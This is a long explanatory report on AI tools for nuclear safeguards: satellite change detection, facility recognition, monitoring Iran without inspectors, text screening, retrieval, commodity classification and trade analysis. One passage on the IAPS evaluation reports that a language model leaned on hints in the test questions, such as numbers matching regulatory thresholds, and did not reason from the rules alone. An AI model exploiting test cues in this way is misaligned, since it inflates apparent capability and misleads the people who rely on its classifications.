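A learned model can ignore much of this noise. It turns each image into lists of numbers that describe its content, as the Model Trainer does with camera footage, and compares those lists instead of the raw pixels. Developers train it on pairs of images in which people have outlined the real changes. These pairs do not have to come from nuclear sites, because a new warehouse in a suburb looks much like a new warehouse inside a reactor fence. Training examples are therefore easier to find for change detection than for any other satellite task.

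The analyst gets a map with the changed areas marked, or a list of sites ranked by how much they have changed. Nearly every working site changes from month to month, so most of these alerts are correct but unimportant. The analyst then has to check them against the state's declaration, because a new building is a reason to ask a question only if the state has not reported it.

The CSIS analysts used this method on Pickaxe Mountain, an underground complex that Iran is building two kilometres south of its Natanz enrichment plant. They compared six years of free radar images from the Sentinel-1 satellites and checked them against Sentinel-2 images, which showed bare soil. They found heavy construction from 2020 to April 2024, a quieter period until January 2026, and then more activity on every road at once. In this last period, the radar reflections grew stronger while the area of bare soil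 shrank, which the analysts took as a sign of traffic and hard surfaces without new excavation.

The analysts then examined a very sharp image from July 2026, which showed new concrete on the roads and around the tunnel entrances, and smaller heaps of excavated rock. They concluded that work had probably moved from digging to building inside the mountain. Because the free images showed when and where activity had increased, the analysts needed only a few of the expensive, sharper ones to identify the work. An inspectorate with thousands of sites and a fixed budget could combine free and expensive images in the same way.

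### Recognising a type of facility

A facility-recognition model takes a tile (a small square cut from a larger image) and returns a label, such as "nuclear power plant", with a score. The main difficulty is a shortage of training examples. Slides from Idaho National Laboratory list 338 reactors but only 242 sites usable for training, spread over about ten reactor types. By comparison, ImageNet, a public photograph collection used to train many image models, has more than a million labelled pictures in a thousand categories. Enrichment and reprocessing plants are far rarer than reactors.

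Developers can enlarge a small training set by rotating the image tiles and adding images of the same site in different seasons. These additions help less than their number suggests because they show no new sites. A fair test has to use sites that were absent from the training images, just as a cask detector has to be tested in halls it was not trained on.

*Deep learning applications on satellite imagery datasets for nuclear nonproliferation and counter-proliferation* (Han, Ha and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that finds artificial structures, which is easier than also identifying their purpose. The model is a U-Net, a network that compresses an image into a coarse summary, expands it back to full size, and labels every pixel as structure or background. Direct connections between the compressing and expanding halves restore fine detail lost in compression. The team chose a version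 called an attention U-Net, which also learns which of that detail to let through.

The team trained the network on a public dataset and its own collection of images of well-known nuclear complexes, then tested it on nuclear facilities in images from other sources. The model found most of the structures of interest but raised some false alarms. The team measured accuracy by counting both correct pixels and correct objects. The object count is closer to what an analyst needs, because a model that outlines a huge turbine hall perfectly but misses three small buildings can still score well on pixels. The model produces a map of building outlines that the analyst can compare with a declared site plan, which would save much of the tracing and leave the interpretation to a person.

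Geospatial foundation models could reduce the need for labels further. Developers train them on millions of unlabelled satellite tiles, for instance by making two altered versions of a tile and adjusting the model until it produces similar lists of numbers for both. The model learns what roofs, roads and terrain look like before anyone labels anything. Archaeologists also search huge areas for a few human-made features. One group trained a model on three million tiles covering two million square kilometres of the Andes, then adapted it with labelled archaeological sites.

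The IAEA would need to test such a model on its own sites before relying on it for safeguards. Participants in its 2025 workshop recommended that the agency develop internal benchmarks for satellite images, which are fixed sets of images with known answers for scoring new models (IAEA). Public benchmarks consist mostly of airports, harbours and housing. An internal one could include images from the sensors the agency buys, the facilities it inspects and the harmless buildings that analysts most often mistake for them. It could also use inspectors' observations on the ground, which outside developers don't have.

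*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), a survey of the field, reports that methods combining thermal images with AI show early promise, but that detection without human analysts is still difficult, partly because states may hide signs of nuclear activity.

### Searching a wide area

Software that recognizes nuclear facilities is more useful for finding undeclared sites than at declared ones, where an analyst already knows what kind of facility to expect. To search a region, the software divides it into tiles and scores each one. The main problem is the low base rate, with perhaps millions of tiles and at most a handful of real sites.

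*Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites* (Marcum, Davis and colleagues, 2017) describes in detail a search of this kind, carried out at the University of Missouri and covering about 88,640 square kilometres of south-eastern China. The missile sites were good targets because they have a distinctive shape, typically a ring of four to six launch pads around a central position.

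The team started with a public list of missile sites around the world. People checked every entry against a satellite image, and more experienced analysts then checked the results, which left 2,570 valid sites. The team dropped 361 that did not fit within the tile size, then trained and tested its search networks on the remaining sites in China, which numbered fewer than 100. The best network reached an average accuracy of 98.2%.

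The network then examined about 19.6 million tiles and flagged about 9,300. A second program merged neighbouring detections into a ranked list of about 2,100 candidate sites. Four people with no experience of satellite images reviewed the list in a web browser in 42 minutes on average. An ordinary visual search of the same area would take about 57 hours. The assisted search was nearly as accurate, and both methods had an F1 score of about 90%.

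The accuracy of 98.2% was a poor guide to how the network would perform in the search. If it had wrongly flagged 1.8% of all tiles, it would have produced about 350,000 alerts. It flagged only 0.05% of them, so it must have been much more reliable on ordinary countryside than on the test images. Even so, nearly all the candidates were false alarms. *Broad area search and detection of surface to air missile sites* (Cannaday, 2020), a follow-up by the same group, reports 16 real sites in a study area of about 90,000 square kilometres, which would make about one candidate in 130 real. The follow-up tried to improve the list by detecting parts of a missile site separately and combining the results.

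A precision below 1% did little harm in this search because a person can dismiss a wrong tile in a second or two. At the same rate, one person could review the candidates for a country of 1.6 million square kilometres in about 13 hours. The F1 score of 90% therefore measures the combined performance of the software and its human reviewers. For example, if there were 16 real sites, finding 14 of them and reporting one false site would give about that score.

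Undeclared nuclear sites would be harder to find than the missile sites in the Missouri experiment, and better networks can only partly solve this. People in that experiment could confirm a missile site by looking at it, since the launch pads are outdoors. Much of the work at a nuclear plant happens indoors, and many of its buildings resemble those of other industries, so a reviewer would often have a list of plausible buildings and no way to tell from above which, if any, were nuclear. Marcum and colleagues had a milder form of this problem. They often could not tell from a single image whether a missile site was active, because crews move the launchers around.

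Dismissing a wrongly flagged image tile takes a moment, but a mistaken report of a secret nuclear plant can harm a country, as past misreadings of satellite images have shown. If software were used to count missiles or silos under a treaty, inspectors could compare its count with a declared number. In safeguards, most countries presumably have no undeclared sites, so nearly every alert there would be false however good the model was.

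One way to get more training examples is to search for the industries a clandestine reactor would depend on, such as steel forges and water treatment plants. These are common enough to train a model on, but also common in countries without a nuclear programme, so finding them can only narrow a search.

### What the IAEA asks partners to supply

In its list of needs for 2026, the IAEA names processing radar data and analysing multispectral, hyperspectral and thermal infrared images among its top priorities for outside support (IAEA). The agency has worked with satellite images for more than 20 years, so the request suggests that its capacity to process these newer types of data has not kept up with the supply. The list also includes better change detection and consistency checks across large volumes of safeguards data, and ways to analyse satellite images together with inspection results on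 a map.

Combining sensors would probably help the agency more than a better model for any one of them. A thermal image may show that a building is warm but not which building it is, and an optical image from the same day can show which one. Participants in the 2025 workshop also pointed to this kind of combination.

### Open-source groups

Non-governmental groups now do some of the same work with images that anyone can buy or download. Open Nuclear Network has studied how radar data can reveal activity at uranium mines, mills, enrichment sites and power plants. At the IAEA's 2022 safeguards symposium, its analysts described how they had studied North Korea by combining satellite images with state media photographs, the wording of official propaganda and third-party reports (Open Nuclear Network's *ONN Participates in the 2022 IAEA Symposium on International Safeguards*). They also presented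 a framework for the ethical decisions analysts face in this work.

Their findings can reach the IAEA. According to Parada and colleagues, some of the agency's investigations of undeclared activities began with information from third parties. The agency checks such information before using it, which is more necessary because images are easy to fabricate.

Outside groups depend on companies for the sharpest images, and governments can influence those companies. In April 2026, during the US-Israeli war with Iran, the Californian company Planet Labs said it would indefinitely withhold images of Iran and the surrounding conflict region. Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters that the US government had asked all satellite image providers to do the same. Journalists also lost access, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images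 from the Iran War* (2026).

Independent analysis continued despite the restriction. CSIS published its study of Pickaxe Mountain that summer, using free European data and images from the European aerospace company Airbus. But a method that needs a new image every few days is vulnerable if one government can interrupt much of the supply, and an interruption is most likely during a war, when inspectors are also absent.

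### Iran without inspectors, 2025 to 2026

The IAEA stopped verification in Iran when Israel attacked on 13 June 2025 and withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month. During the fighting, it relied on commercial satellite images to assess the damage (IAEA (2025)). According to a summary by Iran International, a news outlet, the images cited by the IAEA indicated that the above-ground pilot enrichment plant at Natanz had been destroyed and that there was very significant damage at Fordow. Fordow's centrifuge halls are under a mountain, so the agency's judgement about them must have depended partly on what it knew from earlier inspections.

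The IAEA has since followed developments at most Iranian facilities through commercial images and open sources (IAEA, 2025). In early February 2026, the agency told Iran that it had observed regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to as much as 60%. The Institute for Science and International Security's *New Activity at the Esfahan Nuclear Site* (2026) describes images of the site from 29 January that show six dump trucks full of soil on the approach road and construction vehicles burying one tunnel entrance.

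The traffic could have been Iran moving the material or protecting the entrances against another attack, which soon came. The IAEA asked for access to the tunnels on 6 February, and Iran replied the same day without granting it. According to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify*, the agency had also seen activity at Natanz and Fordow but could not confirm the nature or purpose of any of this activity without visiting the sites.

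Images were most useful for showing damage to known buildings. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February, and by 3 March the IAEA had seen damage to the entrance buildings of the main enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran reported an attack on its heavy water plant at Khondab on 27 March, and images showed severe damage there two days later, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

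Iran told the agency about the Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant in June 2025, and inspectors cancelled their first visit because the bombing began on the day it was due. Iran later said that this plant had also been attacked. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that the agency could not check this statement because it did not know exactly where the plant was, and that by November 2026 it still did not know the exact location or whether the plant contained nuclear material. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency as saying it was "increasingly concerned" about the plant.

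A lack of visible activity was also hard to interpret, because an image records a single moment above ground and activity can move elsewhere. In June 2026, a diplomatic source said the agency's satellite images had shown no activity at important sites, including Isfahan and Natanz, since fighting resumed in February (Space War, *UN nuclear watchdog raises 'proliferation' fears over Iran sites*). CSIS saw no change at Natanz that summer, but Pickaxe Mountain, two kilometres away, was busier than at any time since its initial construction. *Satellite images show Iran rebuilding suspected nuclear weapons site* (Crissy, 2026) reports that other researchers saw repairs and stronger defences at Taleghan 2, a building in the Parchin military complex with past links to nuclear weapons research.

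Israeli intelligence reportedly claimed that Iran had moved centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain. CSIS concluded that its images could "neither refute nor substantiate" this. Its analysts doubted that the complex could enrich uranium yet, because construction was continuing, security had not increased, and they saw only construction vehicles. This inference is reasonable, but it does not establish what was inside. Ynet's *IAEA detects new activity at Iran’s fortified Pickaxe Mountain nuclear site* (2026) reports that Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, likewise said in September 2026 that images showed movement around the site but that inspectors did not know what was happening inside. Iran's president had said a year earlier that satellite images were insufficient and that IAEA inspectors should verify the site's purpose, but Iran has not let them in.

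The largest gap concerns the enriched uranium. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60% when the first attacks began. It had verified 432.9 kg of this and estimated the rest from Iran's reports and past operating records. Inspectors would normally check such material every month. In June 2026, the agency could give no information on the stockpile's size, composition or whereabouts, or on Iran's centrifuges. It had not been able to visit the centrifuge workshops since February 2021.

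Grossi said that month that inspections were "going to happen" under a framework agreement between the United States and Iran (Euronews, *IAEA chief says inspections of Iran's nuclear sites 'going to happen'*, 2026). By mid-November, inspectors had still visited only the Bushehr power plant. At the IAEA's board meeting that week, the United States, Britain, France and Germany pointed out that the agency had gone a year and a half without continuity of knowledge over the highly enriched uranium (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). To restore it, inspectors will have to find the containers and measure their contents.

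## Screening open-source text and nuclear trade data

The papers that a country's scientists publish and the equipment that its companies buy can suggest what goes on inside a building, while satellite images show only the outside. An inspectorate can study both papers and purchases from abroad, but there is far more of either than anyone can read. The International Nuclear Information System (INIS), the IAEA's public library of nuclear literature, adds about 100,000 records a year, and *Transforming INIS* (Bales, 2025) cites estimates that more than 250,000 new documents a year would belong in it.

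### Collecting and ranking text

The IAEA's safeguards department keeps a library of open-source information. According to Parada and colleagues, a program called the Open-Source Information System (OSIS) continuously collects material from the web, and analysts review, label and annotate it every day. Subject experts check each item before it is combined with other evidence about a state.

Analysts also search the scientific literature to see whether a state's publications fit the nuclear work it has declared. A keyword search misses papers that describe a process without using its usual name, and it returns many that use the same word for something else. For example, according to *Using machine learning and natural language processing to enhance uranium mining* (2018), the IAEA's text-analysis program had only obvious words like "uranium" and "nuclear" to distinguish uranium mining from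 other mining. An Australian support project set out to improve the program with machine learning.

A relevance model is trained on documents that analysts kept and documents they rejected. It scores each new document by its similarity to the ones they kept, and analysts read the highest-scoring documents first. The IAEA built a prototype of this for OSIS, together with a classifier that assigns each document to a stage of the nuclear fuel cycle, such as enrichment or reprocessing. Sorting by stage sends each paper to the right specialist and makes discrepancies easier to notice, for example a dozen reprocessing papers from a state that has declared no reprocessing research.

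The most useful measure of a ranking is recall, the share of relevant documents that the analyst reaches in the time available. Suppose 2,000 documents arrive in a day, 40 are relevant, and the analyst can read 200. If the model puts 36 of the 40 in the top 200, recall is 90%. An analyst who read 200 at random would find about four. Schneeweiss and colleagues report that relevance assessment and classification have improved the IAEA's review of information, and the agency counts the ranking of open-source items among the gains AI has already brought, but neither gives a recall figure.

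A model trained on analysts' past choices favours documents like those they already look for, so it may rank research on an unfamiliar process low. The IAEA has shown interest in measuring how similar documents are to each other, which might remedy this. A paper unlike anything a state's researchers had published before would then stand out, whatever its relevance score. The same measure could reveal that two cooperating states are doing the same research.

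### Indexing and translation

The International Nuclear Information System (INIS) is not part of safeguards, but it handles much of the same literature. Experts there used to read each new record and choose index terms from a list of more than 31,000. A program called NADIA now does this from the title and abstract. It combines BERT, an early language model that INIS trained further on nuclear texts, with 234 small neural networks that cover the 11,500 most common terms. It can process up to 3,600 records a day, compared with about 500 for the team of experts.

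Bales reports that 96% to 97% of the records are likely to be well indexed, above the target of 90%. This figure is the share of records to which the program gave a high confidence score, and a high score can accompany a wrong term. For example, NADIA often indexes "30 mg" in an abstract as the isotope magnesium-30. A newer language model that checks the results uses the context to detect the error and suggests deleting the term. To measure accuracy properly, an expert would have to index a random sample without seeing the program's choices.

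INIS also used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to extract titles, authors and dates from about 20,000 scanned German reports on high-temperature reactors and to write summaries in German and English. A specialist had processed about 4,000 of the reports in two years, and INIS expected the model to finish the rest within weeks. The model also correctly translated *Kugelhaufenreaktor* (pebble-bed reactor), which online translators had turned into "Globular Cluster", a group of stars. An analyst searching in English for pebble-bed research would probably miss a report with that mistranslation.

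A second model then suggested improvements to about 40% of the first 3,500 or so records, such as a corrected title, a fuller affiliation or a warning about a missing date. INIS tried several models for this job and found that those without a reasoning step tended to change records that were already correct.

### Comparing publications with declarations

A state with an Additional Protocol must report research on the nuclear fuel cycle, including research that uses no nuclear material. An analyst who finds a paper on such work must find out who did it and where, then check whether it appears in the state's declaration. Language models can extract these details from thousands of papers, but they can make different kinds of errors with each detail.

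Locations in open-source text can be hard to identify because many towns share a name and a news report may say only that a site is "near the border". Argonne National Laboratory's *Optimizing Geospatial Assessments for Nuclear Safeguards Applications with Large Language Models* describes a test of how well such models identify these locations. The team added authoritative geographic data and checks on the model's answers to make the results more reliable. Personal names are also ambiguous, since two papers by "J. Kim" may come from different people. In *Applying Natural Language Processing Techniques to International Safeguards*, three US national laboratories demonstrated a tool for telling such authors apart and NukeLM, a language model for classifying nuclear texts.

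A paper's authors and references can be as informative as its wording. Lee, Song and Yang (2021), in *Nuclear fuel cycle–related R&D classification for implementing the IAEA's additional protocol*, used networks that link articles to their authors and reference lists in order to find research that a state should declare. An article that cites mostly reprocessing papers probably concerns reprocessing, even if its abstract is vague.

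When nothing in the declaration matches a paper, the reason is often ordinary: the author may have done the work while visiting another country, or the laboratory may have changed its name. The model's output is therefore a reason for an analyst to read the paper, and perhaps for the agency to ask the state about it.

### Fabricated answers and retrieval

With a ranked list, the analyst still has to do the reading. A chatbot could answer a question such as "Which institutes in this country have published on laser enrichment?", but it may name an institute that has never done so. Specialists call such plausible but false answers hallucinations.

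Experts at the IAEA's January 2025 workshop regarded false answers as a persistent property of large language models, because of how the models work. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word to follow the text so far. Training makes true statements likely when the subject comes up often in the training text. The model may have seen very little about an obscure institute, so a sentence with the wrong name can be just as likely as one with the right name. Models have become much more capable since the workshop, but a lower error rate does not remove the problem for an inspectorate, because the remaining false answers read just like the true ones and an analyst who has seen few of them is less likely to check.

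Retrieval-augmented generation reduces the problem by giving the model documents to work from. The software cuts the library into short passages and turns each one into an embedding, a list of numbers like those used to search camera footage. When an analyst asks a question, the software turns it into an embedding too, finds the passages with the closest embeddings, and puts them in the prompt with the question. The model writes its answer from those passages and can cite them, so the analyst can open the source.

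Retrieval also lets staff give a model new knowledge without retraining it, which takes a lot of computing power and needs repeating. They can add documents to the library or remove them at any time. Parada and colleagues say that retrieval "at least partially" mitigates fabrication, but the search can fetch the wrong passages and the model can misreport the right ones. Questions with no answer in the library are the hardest. If the library contains nothing on laser enrichment in a country, the search still returns the nearest passages, and the model may build an answer from them. An answer of "none found" is not much better for safeguards, because the analyst cannot tell whether the research does not exist, the library lacks it or the search missed it.

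The IAEA's INIS has avoided offering retrieval-based answers to the public because of concerns about accuracy. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the IAEA has since signed an agreement with Atomic Canyon, a Californian company that makes AI search tools for the nuclear industry, to improve access to the agency's unclassified information. Errors about a state's secret research are harder to correct than errors about a published manual.

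### Knowledge graphs and small models

A knowledge graph stores facts as links between things. One link might connect a researcher to an institute, another the researcher to a paper, and a third the paper to a chemical process. To find out which institutes work on the process, the software follows the links from the process to papers, researchers and then institutes. It can find connections that no single document states and show the analyst every link it used. The workshop suggested that the IAEA assess such graphs as a way to reduce factual errors in generated answers. However, if a language model extracts a link incorrectly, or the software merges two researchers with the same name, the error can affect every answer that relies on it.

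The workshop also advised the agency to solve well-defined tasks with simple, targeted models, partly because the safeguards department has limited computing resources and strict information security rules. A small model can run on the department's own machines, and in some tasks it performs better than a large one. Its mistakes are also simpler, since a relevance classifier can misrank a document but cannot invent one. If the classifier adds up weights for words and phrases, an analyst can see that "solvent extraction" raised the score and judge whether it should have. Large models are better suited to translation and summaries, where an analyst can compare the result with the original text.

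### How the IAEA monitors trade

Libya gave up a secret nuclear weapons programme in 2003. It had bought centrifuge equipment through a network led by the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan, with suppliers in several countries. According to *Responding to verification challenges caused by increasing nuclear-related trade* (Baute and Ardhammar, 2018), the IAEA started analysing nuclear trade in response to the discovery of such networks. In 2017 its analysts wrote about 90 reports for the groups that evaluate states, on subjects such as trade flows and nuclear-related industry.

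Mead's *A day in the life of an IAEA nuclear trade analyst* describes how an analyst gathers a state's declarations, trade databases, industry websites and records of the IAEA's technical assistance, and compares quantities, dates, addresses and descriptions. The agency regularly monitors some goods, including various forms of uranium and reactor parts. It investigates case by case those with many other uses, such as mass spectrometers, lasers and carbon fibre. If the analyst finds an inconsistency, the agency can ask the state about it or send inspectors.

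Trade analysis affects inspections even when nothing looks wrong. Ardhammar, Ayache and colleagues (2021) explain in *Analyzing Information On Nuclear-Related Trade, Industrial Capabilities And Technical Assistance* that it helps evaluators estimate how long a state would need to obtain weapon-usable material, and that this estimate influences how much inspection the state gets.

States supply part of the information under the Additional Protocol, by reporting their exports of specified nuclear equipment and materials every quarter. The IAEA can ask the importing state to confirm these exports. The reporting list covers items designed for nuclear use, such as reactor vessels and centrifuges, and leaves out most general industrial goods.

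Suppliers sometimes receive enquiries that make no sense for the supposed customer. Reports of these enquiries are valuable because they reveal an attempt to buy something even if the supplier refuses and no goods move. Sharing them with the IAEA is voluntary. According to the IAEA Bulletin's *Unfair Trade* (2009), a committee considered proposals for states to share information from suppliers and details of procurement enquiries and refused export licences, but could not agree on specific recommendations.

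### Control lists and customs codes

Governments use control lists to decide which exports need a licence. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, publishes a "trigger list" of items made for nuclear use, whose export triggers a safeguards requirement, and a separate list of dual-use goods. An entry on the dual-use list usually describes a type of product and the technical values above which it needs a licence.

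Customs officers use a different system, the World Customs Organization's Harmonized System, which assigns every traded product a code, mainly so that countries can charge the right duty. The first two digits give the chapter, the first four the heading and the first six the subheading, and countries add digits of their own, according to *HSCodeComp* (2025). More than 200 customs administrations use the system and process over a billion declarations a year, according to *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (2026).

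Customs codes and export-control lists match poorly because they classify goods by different criteria. Nelson notes in *Machine learning for detection of trade in strategic goods* that customs descriptions almost never include the technical specifications that determine whether a product needs a licence. *Learning from South Korea* (Stanley-Lockman, 2018) gives the example of pressure sensors, which have the same code whether they are for car tyres or uranium enrichment. For most goods, one code covers many products that need no licence, and one controlled item may be shipped under several codes. Some nuclear materials are exceptions, such as depleted uranium, whose customs code corresponds closely to the controlled item. Traders also choose the code themselves and can make mistakes. Nelson considers the European Commission's table linking the two systems very useful as a guide, but not as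 a means of checking shipments systematically.

### Classifying an item from its description

An exporter or government office has to decide whether a product is on a control list, and language software suits this task because much of the evidence is text. South Korea has worked on this for longer than most countries. After it won a contract in 2009 to build four reactors in the United Arab Emirates, its nuclear export-control institute, KINAC, had to review thousands of technical documents.

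Yang, Yoon and Shin (2017), in *Study on Efficiency Improvement of Strategic Item Classification Through Intelligent System*, describe the software KINAC built. One part leads the reviewer through the steps that experienced colleagues follow, and drafts the report. Another searches 16,000 earlier documents for similar cases in about three minutes. Reviewers could previously search only by file name. It compares documents by weighting each word:

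weight = frequency in this document × log (number of documents ÷ number containing the word)

A word that appears in all 16,000 documents has a weight of zero, because the logarithm of 1 is zero, while a word that appears in only 160 has a high weight. Two documents that share many rare words are probably about the same topic. Yang and colleagues estimate that the software shortens report writing by at least 30%. They also say it makes decisions more consistent, but they do not measure how often the decisions are right.

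The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI) tried a deep-learning classifier that predicts the decision itself. In *A Comparison of Deep-learning Algorithms for Classifying Strategic Items* (2021), Ryu, Kim and colleagues used the institute's own classification applications and manuals, leaving out drawings and foreign-language files. General word models did not cover the specialised vocabulary, so the team trained a new one on these documents. They compared four kinds of neural network, using 80% of the data for training and 20% for testing. They judged a convolutional network and a type of recurrent network most suitable, partly because applications follow no set order and these networks were less sensitive to order.

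The paper shows accuracy only as curves during training. Its successor, *A Study on Development of Deep-Learning Based Strategic Item Classification System* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2023), reports that a few networks were effective in preliminary tests and that cleaning the documents first improved accuracy, but it also gives no overall figure. An accuracy figure alone would be weak evidence of performance, since a program that always answered "uncontrolled" could score well if few applications concerned controlled items. The data also come from one institute, and a classifier trained on its documents might do worse on a pump manufacturer's catalogue. KAERI plans to use the system to support people's decisions on the trigger list, which limits the harm from such errors.

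Large language models can attempt commodity classification without special training. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, gave Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model from Anthropic, example questions and a tool for looking up US regulations. IAPS's *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification* reports that the model combined rules from different parts of the regulations, converted units correctly and identified a controlled AI circuit board from a picture. It also used hints in the questions, such as numbers that matched a threshold in the rules. Real applications bury such numbers in long data sheets, and IAPS calls for a proper benchmark with realistic documents and unusual items.

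IAPS argues that human review of the model's answers would save no labour, because checking a classification takes as much effort as making one. On this view, a model is useful only if it is at least as reliable as a licensing officer. This standard may be too strict. The reviewer must still make the judgement, but a model that points to the right entry and definition reduces the searching, and the Korean software saved time while people still made the decisions. The argument is stronger for an item that seems to need no licence, because a reviewer can confirm that answer only by considering every entry that might apply.

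Work on customs codes has found the same weakness as work on text. *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow* reports that a model without access to the tariff list will readily make up codes. Its system for Chinese customs codes makes the model follow a fixed sequence of steps set by engineers. A simple program can catch invented codes by looking them up, but it can't catch real codes that belong to a different product, and those errors matter more for export control.

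### Comparing what countries report

Every international shipment should appear twice in trade statistics, as an export from one country and an import into another. If one country reports selling 50 tonnes of a metal and the other reports buying 30, the 20-tonne gap needs explaining. Customs authorities use such "mirror" comparisons mainly to find unpaid duty. A model can learn the usual gap for each product and pair of countries, and flag unusual gaps.

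Most gaps between export and import records have harmless causes. A ship that leaves in December may arrive in January, and two customs offices may choose different codes for the same goods. Import values normally include freight and insurance, while export values do not. An analyst can therefore use an unusual gap to decide where to look, but can conclude little else from it.

The Joint Research Centre has helped the IAEA find and evaluate trade data since 2007, and it has built software that lets analysts search control lists and customs codes together. Its latest product is the *Nuclear Trade Atlas* (Versino, Heine and colleagues, 2026), a book and online tool that maps trade under customs codes associated with nuclear goods. The Centre's accompanying data, as the Joint Research Centre describes them, include a measure called revealed comparative advantage:

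advantage = product's share of the country's exports ÷ product's share of world exports

If a type of pump makes up 0.2% of a country's exports and 0.05% of the world's, the ratio is 4, which suggests that the country has an industry specialising in such pumps. The ratio helps in judging what a state could make for itself, and calculating it does not require machine learning.

The atlas is less suited to finding mismatches because it uses a version of the United Nations trade statistics in which French economists have already reconciled the two sides' reports. This reconciliation gives a better picture of total trade but removes the gaps an investigator would look for. The codes also cover non-nuclear goods, as Versino and colleagues acknowledge. For an earlier edition, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) estimated how likely trade under each code was to be nuclear-relevant and kept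 only the highest-ranked codes, according to PNNL's *Nuclear Trade Atlas 2016-2020*.

### Shipment fingerprints

Records of individual shipments contain more detail than national totals. PNNL's *Trade Data Analysis* describes a database with terabytes of trade records, including senders, recipients, routes, values and weights. The laboratory uses machine learning to derive "commodity fingerprints" from such data, which are combinations of measurements typical of a product. A precision instrument and a cheap one may share a customs code but differ greatly in price per kilogram.

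In *Machine Learning For Detecting Nuclear-related Strategic Trade*, Nelson (2021) proposes a way to train a model to recognise shipments of a controlled product. A customs authority starts with past exports under the product's licence category and looks up which customs codes the exporters used. It then collects the ordinary shipments under the same codes. Controlled goods are scarce in the data, so the authority balances the two groups by adding examples of controlled shipments or removing some of the ordinary ones. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then learns to separate the groups by value, quantity, weight, customs code and destination. Nelson also proposes a technique that matches the text of shipping records.

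Balancing the training data helps the model learn, but its scores are misleading if the test data are balanced too. Suppose a model finds 90% of controlled shipments and wrongly flags 5% of the others. On a test set with equal numbers of each, about 95% of its alerts are right. In 2018, licensed goods made up 2.7% of US exports by value. If the share of shipments were the same, 10,000 of them would produce 243 correct alerts and about 487 false ones, a precision of 33%. If only 10 of the 10,000 shipments contained the product in question, precision would fall below 2%.

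### Mapping company networks

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and the Center for Advanced Defense Studies, two non-governmental organisations in Washington, ran a two-year pilot that used public data to look for potentially high-risk companies and other entities in nuclear trade. NTI's *Signals in the Noise* reports that machine learning produced 50 new leads from more than four million trade records. The project found twice as many of these entities as earlier manual work had, and automated data preparation could save analysts hundreds of hours.

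Physics Today's *New tools are proposed to prevent nuclear proliferation* describes a deep-learning model trained on the shipments of companies with no known connection to weapons programmes, so that it learned what ordinary trade looks like. The model flagged shipments that did not fit, and experts examined them. The US government later added at least ten entities found by the project to an export-control list, including four found with this method.

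This is the best evidence that such screening can find companies that matter to a government. The ten listings do not show the method's precision, because NTI does not say how many of the 50 leads proved to be real concerns. They also do not show how many companies the models missed. The experts' screening contributed to the result, and without it the models would have produced only a list of unusual shipments.

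PNNL has compared company networks by representing each one as a graph, with links between companies, and counting the changes needed to turn one graph into another. It can also compare the same company in different periods to study events in its history. In *Automated Detection of Anomalous Shipping Manifests to Identify Illicit Trade*, PNNL grouped similar shipping records to help find transactions related to nuclear smuggling.

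All these methods depend on knowing which records refer to the same company. Names vary in spelling, language and abbreviation, and addresses change. Charatsis, Gastelum and colleagues list this problem, known as entity resolution, among the field's open research challenges. Software that treats one company as two breaks a link in the network, while merging two companies can attach one firm's history to an innocent firm with a similar name.

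### Lawful trade and late data

Even when a model correctly flags a shipment of controlled goods, the trade is usually lawful, because most of these goods go to ordinary customers with a licence. To find a violation, an analyst has to compare the shipment with licences, which governments hold and outside groups rarely see. The IAEA can compare it with the state's declaration, but many dual-use goods do not have to appear there.

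Trade data are even less reliable for predicting the behaviour of whole countries. *Integrating Econometrics and Artificial Intelligence to Assess the Impact of Trade* describes a Korean model of national proliferation risk. The customs code for signalling explosives contributed most to its predictions, followed by those for inorganic bases and a type of pump. There are more than 5,000 customs codes, and only a handful of countries have ever developed nuclear weapons, so imports under some codes will match those countries by chance. An inspectorate could not reasonably use flare imports as grounds for treating a country differently.

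The data are also old by the time analysts get them. The *Nuclear Trade Atlas* appeared in May 2026 and covers 2020 to 2024, so its newest figures were more than a year old. The Joint Research Centre's *Strategic Trade Atlas 2019-2023*, which covers military and dual-use goods in general, has a similar delay. National statistics offices publish sooner, but only as totals by country and code, without buyers' names. A single unusual machine does not show up in a total that includes hundreds of ordinary ones. Shipment records do name the buyer, but according to NTI their availability is uneven, and trade patterns differ between regions, so a model trained on one region's records may flag normal business in another.

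## Verifying arms-control agreements

Safeguards cover material that states have promised to keep out of weapons, whereas arms-control agreements limit weapons that already exist, usually between nuclear-armed rivals. The treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, limited the number or types of weapons ready for use, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023). Each country checked the other with its own satellites and inspectors, without an agency like the IAEA between them.

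A safeguards inspector tries to measure exactly how much uranium or plutonium a container holds, and of what kind. The same measurement on a warhead would reveal part of its design. The owner would not allow this, and an international inspectorate also has reason to avoid learning design details, because the NPT forbids nuclear-weapon states to help others acquire nuclear weapons. An arms-control inspector therefore has to confirm a statement such as "this is a warhead" while learning as little else as possible.

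### After New START

The New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (New START), in force from February 2011, was the last agreement limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces. It allowed each side 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, 1,550 deployed warheads, and 800 launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not. A launcher counted as deployed if it held a missile, and a bomber counted as one warhead however many it carried.

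The two sides exchanged data on the number and location of their weapons, notified each other of changes and put a unique identifier on every item the treaty covered. Inspectors checked samples of the declared data at short notice, up to 18 times a year. They visited both bases with deployed weapons and sites that held only non-deployed ones, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

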